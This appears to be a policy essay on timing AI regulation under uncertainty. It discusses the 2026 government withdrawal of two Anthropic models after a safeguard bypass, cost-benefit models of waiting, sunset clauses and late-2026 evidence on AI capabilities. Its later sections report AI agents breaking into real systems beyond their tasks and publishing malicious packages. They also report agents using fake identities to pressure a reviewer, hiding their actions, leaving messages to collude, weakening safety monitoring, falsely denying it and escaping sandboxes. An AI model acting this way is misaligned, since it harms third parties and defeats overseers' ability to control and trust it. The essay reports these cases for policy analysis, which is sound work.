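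These effects are serious, and anyone who claims that technology regulation does little harm should account for them. But we can't assume frontier AI laws would have the same effects, because the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including one-person app makers, while the main duties in the California and New York laws fall on a handful of very large companies. A law that required every developer to get a license would be more like the GDPR.

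Foreign rivals may also gain. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, warns that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning shows little more than that the risk is plausible. If the risk is real, it weakens the case for a restriction in two ways. The country that restricts AI loses business even if AI is safe, which raises the cost of a false alarm. And if AI is dangerous, rivals abroad may build the dangerous system anyway, so the restriction prevents a smaller share of the harm.

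Badly designed rules can outlast the reasons for them. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law with heavy steam engines in mind. It dropped the flag in 1878, but light motor cars had to obey the low speed limits until 1896. Legislators can reduce this risk by giving a law an expiry date, although a useful law may then lapse through neglect.

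### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish these costs, or even to tell whether an alarm was false. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and went to the public.

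Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then told the treasury secretary. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Just after five o'clock, a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched both models off for everyone. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable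 5 came back on 1 July.

Lutnick "gave no basis" for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), although he cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Officials gave their reasons elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the government had warned Anthropic of a flaw in the model and that the company's chief executive had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this, telling Fox Business that Anthropic had received no details and had never refused (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* repeats a different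 reason from another official, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks", not from a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to another part of the department and said no review by other agencies was necessary.

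Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing it down. The technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same material and found that many could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also wrote that researchers at the government's testing center agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, before and after the changes it made in response to the bypass.

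Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the report's contents. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking for the models' return.

The alarm was probably false if the hazard was that this bypass gave attackers something new, but officials may have feared something broader. Herrera and Nolan cite reporting by *The Washington Post* that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had lost officials' trust by adding about 50 organizations to an approved list of Mythos users. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Tests of the bypass can't show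 whether it was safe to let so many people use models this capable, and the absence of a known disaster since 1 July is weak evidence that it was, because so little time has passed. Politics may also have played a part. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that this raised serious questions about the motive.

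The withdrawal did limited damage to most customers. Gartner (2026), a research firm, pointed out that Fable 5 had been live for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* judged substantial harm to business users unlikely, because most had not yet built anything on the model. In Forrester's view, the longer-lasting burden is that companies now have to plan for a model being withdrawn without notice, for example by testing a substitute in advance. People who defend computer systems had more to lose. Moussouris wrote that the controls risked "kneecapping our defenses", because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers and fix them faster.

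Some problems remained after the models returned. Anthropic's new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CyberScoop expected this to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. Anthropic has not published an estimate of lost revenue from the episode. In its prospectus, it warns that measures like this could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It separately warns of "material revenue losses" from the government's decision in February to stop using Anthropic's models.

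Several observers predicted that foreign rivals would benefit. Fortune (2026) suggested that users might turn to open models, including Chinese ones, that no government can switch off. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned of a threat to American innovation, and Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted the conflict with a federal program to sell American AI to allies. All three appeared in June, before anyone could have measured whether customers were leaving. Forrester advised against switching to a foreign supplier because that supplier's own government might also interfere.

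In return, the government got the new filter and Anthropic's promise of expanded early access to future models. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a bypass is. But the fair comparison is with a less disruptive measure. If Anthropic would have built the filter while Fable 5 stayed online, the withdrawal added only the protection of those two and a half weeks. If Sacks is right that the company refused to act, the government may have needed the threat. The accounts conflict, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted without it.

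The precedent has outlasted the ban. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for approval to release it widely. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" but objects that Congress never authorized such a system. An executive order of 2 June had described government access to new models before release as voluntary. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the administration still hadn't published the framework and that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Companies therefore can't know what evidence would get their next model withdrawn.

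An engineer told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's employees joked about their company having "snitched". If reporting a weakness to officials can get a product taken off the market, other companies have a reason to keep quiet, and governments may hear about fewer real dangers.

### Who pays

Hill's word "injustice" suggests he cared about who a false alarm hurts, which the threshold rule does not take into account. The mill owner would have paid for the better oil, while the spinner would have got cancer if nobody changed the oil. Pregnant women lost a treatment when a company withdrew Bendectin to escape lawsuits. In June 2026, the people who lost access to the model included Anthropic's own foreign staff, who had done nothing wrong. An attacker using the model would have harmed other people, such as hospital patients and bank customers, who had no say in its release either.

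A government can shift some of the cost of a precaution from the people it restricts to taxpayers. Under the Clean Air Act the public paid most of the cost of a new fireplace, so a household that had to give up coal lost less, whether or not the danger was real. A government that withdraws an AI model on weak evidence could similarly compensate the model's customers, or give security teams supervised access while it investigates. Compensation doesn't reduce the total cost of a false alarm, because taxpayers bear the expense. But it partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about burdens on people who have done no harm, and it gives officials a reason to consider the cost before they act.

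## What waiting teaches and what it forecloses

Hill warned against postponing action that present knowledge appears to demand, and a government that investigates an AI model before deciding whether to restrict it is postponing action. But he didn't object to every delay. Earlier in the address, he said that sometimes only repeating the circumstances and observations can show whether a suspicious association is a true hazard or the result of chance. He never explained how to tell a useful delay from a harmful one. Economists took up that problem in the 1970s, mostly in arguments about the natural environment.

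### The value of information

The value of information is how much better off people can expect to be if they learn something before they choose. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change their choice.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, applied the idea to irreversible decisions, and the French economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government can keep the forest now and still clear it later, but it can't get the forest back after clearing it.

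Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing the forest earns 10 this year. From next year, the farmland will be worth 50 more than the forest if the forest contains nothing special, and 40 less if it contains a plant that yields a valuable drug. The two are equally likely. Clearing the forest now has an expected gain of 10 + 25 − 20 = 15, so it looks better than keeping the forest forever. But if botanists will have the answer within a year, the government can keep the forest until then and clear it only if they find nothing. Waiting has an expected gain of 25, because there is a half chance of gaining 50. It gives up this year's 10 but avoids the expected loss of 20 from destroying the plant, so it is worth 10 more than clearing now. Economists call this advantage the quasi-option value.

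The advantage of waiting disappears if the botanists won't learn anything. According to the OECD chapter, when ignorance can't be resolved, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". The chapter cites only a few attempts to measure quasi-option value in practice. One study, of tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about how much the forests are worth.

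### Two irreversibilities

Only one choice in the forest example is irreversible, so the prospect of learning clearly favors keeping the trees. Deciding when to regulate a hazard is harder because both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) says that the two irreversibilities "work in opposite directions". One reason to wait is that a power company required to install equipment to clean its smoke can't recover the money if the smoke turns out to be harmless. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years even if governments later cut emissions drastically, which is a reason to act.

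The first effect can be large. In Pindyck's simplest model, a government can end a kind of pollution at a cost it can't recover, while the harm done by each unit of pollution rises and falls unpredictably. If the discount rate is 4% a year and the harm typically changes by 20% a year (illustrative figures), then under the model's formula the government should wait until the harm is twice as high as an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would require. The doubling depends on the assumption that reversing the policy would recover none of the cost.

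Economic models support neither side in every case. According to Pindyck, Charles Kolstad found that if pollution is permanent and the policy against it is fully reversible, faster learning is a reason to pollute less now. If some of the policy's cost is unrecoverable, faster learning can be a reason to pollute either less or more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expected scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only under certain conditions. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, accept that irreversibility is a reason to preserve flexibility, but conclude that the general advice to preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh that reason.

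The permanence of an AI catastrophe is a reason to act early, and the difficulty of repealing laws is a reason to wait, but pointing out either one doesn't establish which reason is stronger.

### A hazard and a test

In an example with invented numbers, a hazard has a 10% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 1,000 if it is. Officials can prevent the whole loss by spending 50 now. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 100, so under the threshold rule it is better to act now than never to act.

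Officials can also wait for a free test that always gives the right answer. If the hazard isn't real, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, they pay 50 for the measure once they have the result, and they also suffer whatever harm has become unavoidable in the meantime. Let d be that harm as a share of the total loss. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.1 × (1,000d + 50) = 100d + 5

Waiting has an expected cost of 100d + 5, where d is the share of the harm that waiting makes unavoidable. The 100d is the expected harm from acting late, and the 5 is a 10% chance of having to pay 50. Acting now costs 50, so waiting is better if d is below 0.45. If d is zero, waiting costs 5 instead of 50, so the test is worth 45.

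Now suppose the test misses half of real hazards, though it never raises a false alarm. There is a 5% chance that the hazard is real and the test finds it, which costs 1,000d + 50. There is also a 5% chance that the hazard is real and the test misses it, in which case officials do nothing and suffer the full 1,000. The expected cost of waiting is

0.05 × (1,000d + 50) + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50d + 52.5

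This is more than 50 even when d is zero, so waiting is always worse than acting now. A clean result would lower the probability of a real hazard only from 10% to about 5.3%, and a measure that costs 50 and prevents a loss of 1,000 is worth taking at any probability above 5%. Even if the delay did no harm, the test would have no value, because officials would have to act whatever it showed.

How reliable the test has to be depends on how much harm becomes unavoidable before the result arrives.

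| Share of harm that becomes unavoidable | Cost of waiting for a perfect test | Waiting is better if the test misses fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 47% of real hazards |
| 20% | 25 | 33% |
| 40% | 45 | 9% |
| 45% | 50 | (never better) |

Whether waiting is better also depends on the cost of the measure. If acting cost 90 instead of 50, waiting would be better even with the test that misses half of real hazards, as long as less than 71% of the harm became unavoidable. The evidence must still be timely and reliable enough to justify waiting, but it can come later or be less reliable when the measure costs more.

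### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this choice the "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The two sides of the dilemma correspond to Pindyck's two irreversibilities, rules and damage that are hard to undo.

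The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, is already robust. For dangers that might come from future systems, researchers have to rely on models, laboratory studies and theory. A government that waits for better data on fraud will probably get it, because fraud keeps happening, but it is much less clear that it would get useful data about a global catastrophe in time.

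The harm a delay makes unavoidable depends partly on how companies release their models. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026 because customers used it through the company's own systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open model after release. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, it is mostly too late to keep it from attackers, and d may be well above the limits in the table.

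Legislators need time too. California's SB 53 took effect fifteen months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was fast for a new kind of law. A warning six months before a disaster gives a company enough time to withdraw its model, but it probably comes too late for a legislature that hasn't yet written a bill.

### Whether a warning would come first

Officials in the example wait for a test, but with AI they would wait for warnings, such as worrying evaluation results or incidents that do limited damage. The miss rate is then the probability that a real danger would lead to catastrophe without a usable warning.

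There are good reasons to expect warnings. Abilities often grow in steps that researchers can measure. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI agents at the end of 2025 could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Misuse also tends to start small. Criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A system able to shut down a country's power grid would probably have predecessors that broke into less important networks, and officials could learn from those attacks.

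But some abilities appear suddenly, and Bengio and colleagues write that new ones sometimes emerge unpredictably. They also consider it plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI begins to speed up AI research. In that case, catastrophe could follow the first warning before any legislature had time to act.

People or AI systems may also conceal a danger. Casper and colleagues note that the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available before 2020, and that companies have since become more selective about what they disclose. A misaligned system might hide its aims until after its release.

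Tests can also fail without any concealment. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the unreliable relationship between how a system does on tests before release and how useful or risky it is in the real world. Tests often make systems look more useful than they are, because real tasks are messier, so a high score on a hacking test could be a false alarm. But Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer whose model improved on such a test might conclude that it had become safer when it had only become more capable.

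Some harms are also much easier to test for than others. Casper and colleagues observe that developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly hostile statements about a group, but that the model will still show subtler biases in the words it associates with that group. Officials who wait for evidence will therefore tend to learn about dangers that are easy to measure, and may mistake a lack of evidence about the others for safety.

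Officials can also receive a warning and ignore it. British governments took 27 years to act on their own committee's finding about spinning oil. A warning that nobody acts on is as bad as a missed one, so a government deciding whether to wait should include its own record of responding to evidence when it estimates the miss rate.

Nobody can put a reliable number on that rate for AI. It is probably much lower for cyberattacks, which leave victims and evidence, than for a system that hides its aims. If the stakes are anything like those in the example, postponing a measure that imposes little burden makes sense only if more than half of real dangers would become apparent in time and little harm would become unavoidable before they did. That may be true of cyberattacks, but it is a lot to assume about deception. Postponing a long halt to AI development requires much weaker assumptions.

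### Deaths that researchers could count

People could learn about the dangers of smoking by waiting, because it killed people one at a time and researchers could count the deaths and compare groups. They found that the death rate from lung cancer rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked, which Hill thought added "a very great deal" to the simpler finding that smokers had a higher death rate than non-smokers. Governments that delayed let people die, but each year of delay gave them better evidence, and they could still act to save others.

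A single global catastrophe wouldn't produce evidence in this way. We would have no second planet with less AI to compare with ours, and no series of earlier catastrophes of the same kind. The unavoidable share of the harm might stay close to zero for years and then reach 100% within days, too late for anyone to use what they had learned.

Hill thought people could draw conclusions without repetition. He called the cancers at the nickel refinery "a unique event" and said there was no difficulty in making up our minds about it. But the refinery was only one workplace, so Hill could compare its workers with the national population and with men who joined after the process changed. A catastrophe that happened once and affected everyone would allow neither comparison.

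Hill also knew that people can learn by acting. Under "experiment", one of his nine viewpoints, he asked whether a disease becomes less common after people reduce the dust in a workshop, change a lubricating oil or stop smoking. He thought this evidence, which a government gives up by waiting, could provide the strongest support for a causal explanation.

The same method would work for AI harms that happen often. If a company added a fraud filter and fraud through its model fell, the company would have learned that the model had contributed to the fraud and that the filter helped. The method wouldn't work for a rare catastrophe. If a government restricted advanced AI and no catastrophe followed for ten years, supporters would credit the restriction, critics would say there had never been any danger, and the ten years would give little reason to prefer either view.

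### Rules that outlast their reasons

The best argument for delay is that regulators who act early must guess which systems will be dangerous, and their guess may soon be out of date. SB 1047 relied largely on the computing power used in training. But Bengio and colleagues reported that by early 2026, improvements came increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training and from letting a model use more computing power when it answers.

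An outdated rule might also survive long after its flaws were widely known. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to bear the same expense, and the agency created to enforce the rule has an interest in keeping it. In the California report on frontier AI, Bommasani and colleagues agree that early choices can shape a technology's development for a long time, citing the early design of the internet, but they take this as a reason to assess risks early and build in safety from the start. If early choices last, the effects of having no rule also last, because companies build products and habits around its absence.

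Legislators can reduce the danger of a lasting mistake with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to evaluate the law by a set date but leaves it in force.

In the worked example, suppose that setting the measure up accounts for 10 of the 50 units of cost, and keeping it going after the result of the perfect test arrives accounts for the other 40. If officials act now and drop the measure when the test shows that the hazard isn't real, they incur 10 for certain and 40 with a probability of 10%, for an expected cost of 14. Waiting still costs 100d + 5, so it is better only if d is below 0.09, compared with 0.45 when officials couldn't drop the measure. But if they drop an unnecessary measure only half the time, acting now costs 32 and the limit rises to 0.27. The argument for delay is therefore weaker if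 governments do end rules they don't need.

### Whether sunset clauses work

Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, and many states followed. By the 1990s enthusiasm had faded, and several had repealed their laws or settled for audits. Ryan Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, published by the Archbridge Institute, summarizes his study with Tanner Jones of about 60 years of state data. The study found that states that adopted sunset laws had, on average, about 27% higher output per person within ten years, with the gains tapering off after about five.

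An effect that large is hard to believe, and Quandt reports that it shrank meaningfully when he and Jones left out states without a good match for comparison. Some groups of states had negative results. His explanation for the fading gains is more convincing than the 27% figure. He says the first reviews cleared out a backlog of agencies that did little good, and then the surviving agencies learned how to pass them. He concludes that sunset laws work only if the threat of expiry is credible. Most of this evidence concerns agencies. An AI law would need sunset provisions that apply to individual rules, and only four states applied their sunset laws that way.

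Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, surveyed international experience with sunset and review clauses and found that they had so far done little to reduce regulatory burdens. It also found little evidence about how the different types work. In theory, a sunset clause puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a rule, but the influential groups that got the rule adopted are often still there when it comes up for renewal.

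Two other sources are more favorable. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review*, a comparison of all fifty states, found that sunset provisions were the most effective kind of review for reducing the amount of regulation, though this doesn't show whether the rules removed were bad ones. In Texas, a standing commission reviews agencies on a schedule. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) credits one round of the commission's work with 100 changes to statutes, 106 instructions to managers and an estimated $135 million in savings over five years. It puts the savings since 1985 at $17 for every dollar the state has spent on the process. Savings are easier to count than disasters prevented, so the Texas figures are weak evidence about safety rules, but they do suggest that reviews accomplish more when somebody has the staff and the duty to carry them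 out.

Supporters also hope that sunset clauses make laws easier to pass, since opponents know the law will come up for renewal. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this on 1,639 American adults, who read about proposed laws on drug overdoses or public health insurance with or without an expiry date. The clauses didn't increase support overall, though they did make liberals more willing to accept conservative laws. Conservatives were no more willing to accept liberal ones. The study tested members of the public rather than legislators, and none of the laws concerned AI, but the results suggest that a senator can't rely on a sunset clause to win over opponents of AI regulation.

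A sunset clause can also end a rule that people still need. Underhill and Ayres mention the 1994 federal ban on assault weapons, which lapsed and which its supporters have failed to reinstate. According to a study for the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favors free markets, legislatures also use sunset reviews to bargain with the executive branch, so a rule's survival may depend on an unrelated dispute. Rules can also lapse through neglect. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* describes a federal agency's plan to review most of its rules every ten years. The agency had thousands of rules to review, and any with significant effects on small businesses would have expired automatically if it missed the deadline.

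Automatic expiry is more dangerous for AI because the tests are unreliable. In the worked example, if the test misses half of real hazards, a clean result still leaves a 5.3% chance of losing 1,000. Keeping the measure costs 40 and prevents an expected loss of about 53, so a legislature should not let it expire just because the test found nothing.

Whether a rule expires by default should therefore depend on how much harm it would do if kept too long. A cheap disclosure requirement would do little, so it can stay in force while officials review it every year or two. If a government halts AI development on thin evidence, the halt should expire unless legislators vote to continue it, because an unnecessary halt would do great damage every year it lasted. When a rule applies only above some threshold, such as an amount of computing power, Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to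 replace the measure as well as change the number. California could then stop defining dangerous models by training computation without repealing the law and starting again.

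## What the evidence showed by late 2026

Anyone who delays a decision about AI to wait for more evidence has to look at that evidence when it arrives, and a good deal arrived in 2026. It bears on three questions that people often confuse: whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities, whether they are misaligned, and how much harm they have done. A model might be able to shut down a power grid but never try to, and a badly misaligned model might be too weak to do much damage.

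In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. But they saw progress in some of those abilities, such as working without help, and noted that experts disagreed about the risk. They also knew of no cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human direction.

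### Breaking into a hardened network

The clearest change since February is in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for them to attack. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), a model first got through AISI's small, weakly defended network in April. By December two OpenAI models had got through its hardest one, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

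Zero Energy imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to take administrative control of the research department's computers (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

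Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since GPT-6.2 Astra would have had less than a 5% chance of achieving them if its true success rate were below about 78%. The serious doubts are about the setup. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI defender responded to the attack. One Windows security feature was off for technical reasons, and the computers lacked the latest patches. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most real companies, Zero Energy used no cloud services.

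An alert security team would have time to notice a 15-hour attack, so the test doesn't show that the models could succeed against a well-staffed bank. But many organizations have nobody watching their networks overnight. AISI also pointed out that a bigger budget or human guidance could make the models more effective.

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, found a similar jump on different tests. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but still failed more than 60% of them.

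These results fit part of OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. (A model can also qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many critical real-world systems.) The model's refusals limit how far the public can use this capability. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model, though OpenAI also monitors accounts.

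### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptography that internet users rely on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so organizations will have to replace the affected methods. The newer US standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are not affected, and the companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public.

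The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The Record (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the announcement as a strong sign that no collapse of cryptography is imminent. Others could read it with alarm, because both companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The companies also warned that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

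In July, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a way to weaken HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a better attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither finding affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at this, because the world was already choosing replacements for its old methods. The December weaknesses fit this optimistic view less well, since they concern methods people still rely on. HAWK is also a new method, designed to resist quantum computers, so new methods need testing against AI too.

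### Help with biological weapons

The evidence on biology is weaker and older. Several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices build a biological weapon.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the question more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Some could use AI models, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily produce. When the researchers pooled the results for individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

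The novices with AI did no better at the whole job, but so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The range of estimates for individual tasks includes more than a doubling. The trial also tested models from mid-2025. The jump in hacking ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly such a result can go out of date, although being good at hacking doesn't make a model good at guiding someone through laboratory work.

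### Claude models in other people's systems

The most detailed evidence of misalignment comes from Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model's task was to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products.

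Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious package in the public repository that most people use to install software written in the Python programming language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

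In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Two months later, the company no longer took those statements at face value. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let it continue, and that the model was reckless, meaning willing to do harm to finish a task.

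Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. In some incidents the model tried to stop. These findings limit what the incidents show, because a model that breaks into a company to complete an exercise poses a different danger from one that is waiting for a chance to take power.

The assessment is less reassuring about tests, because Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable and which had only slightly worse alignment scores. Anthropic now calls dropping those tasks a mistake.

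When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right that it was, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

### Deception in a British test

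The finding that Claude hid nothing applies only to those four incidents. In late July AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent left messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

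AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off safeguards against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI couldn't be certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people.

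Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Anthropic had found only four incidents in a search of some 481 million transcripts. The two figures are compatible because in most of the transcripts the model had neither internet access nor a reason to attack anyone, while AISI's exercise gave it both. The transcript search is more relevant to a sceptic who wants to know how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and the AISI result to someone who worries about a capable agent with a hard task and an open internet connection.

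### OpenAI's agents

In July, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test it was taking, Willison (2026) recounts. OpenAI later said that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported. In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor (Information Age, 2026).

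On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News (2026) reports that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A false denial is harder to attribute to eagerness than a break-in is, because the denial did nothing to complete the agent's task.

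OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. This result and Anthropic's replication suggest that companies can train models to respect boundaries better. In both cases, though, the developer designed the tests and graded its own model.

### A well-behaved model that suspects a test

In November Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security (2026) reports that the company ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

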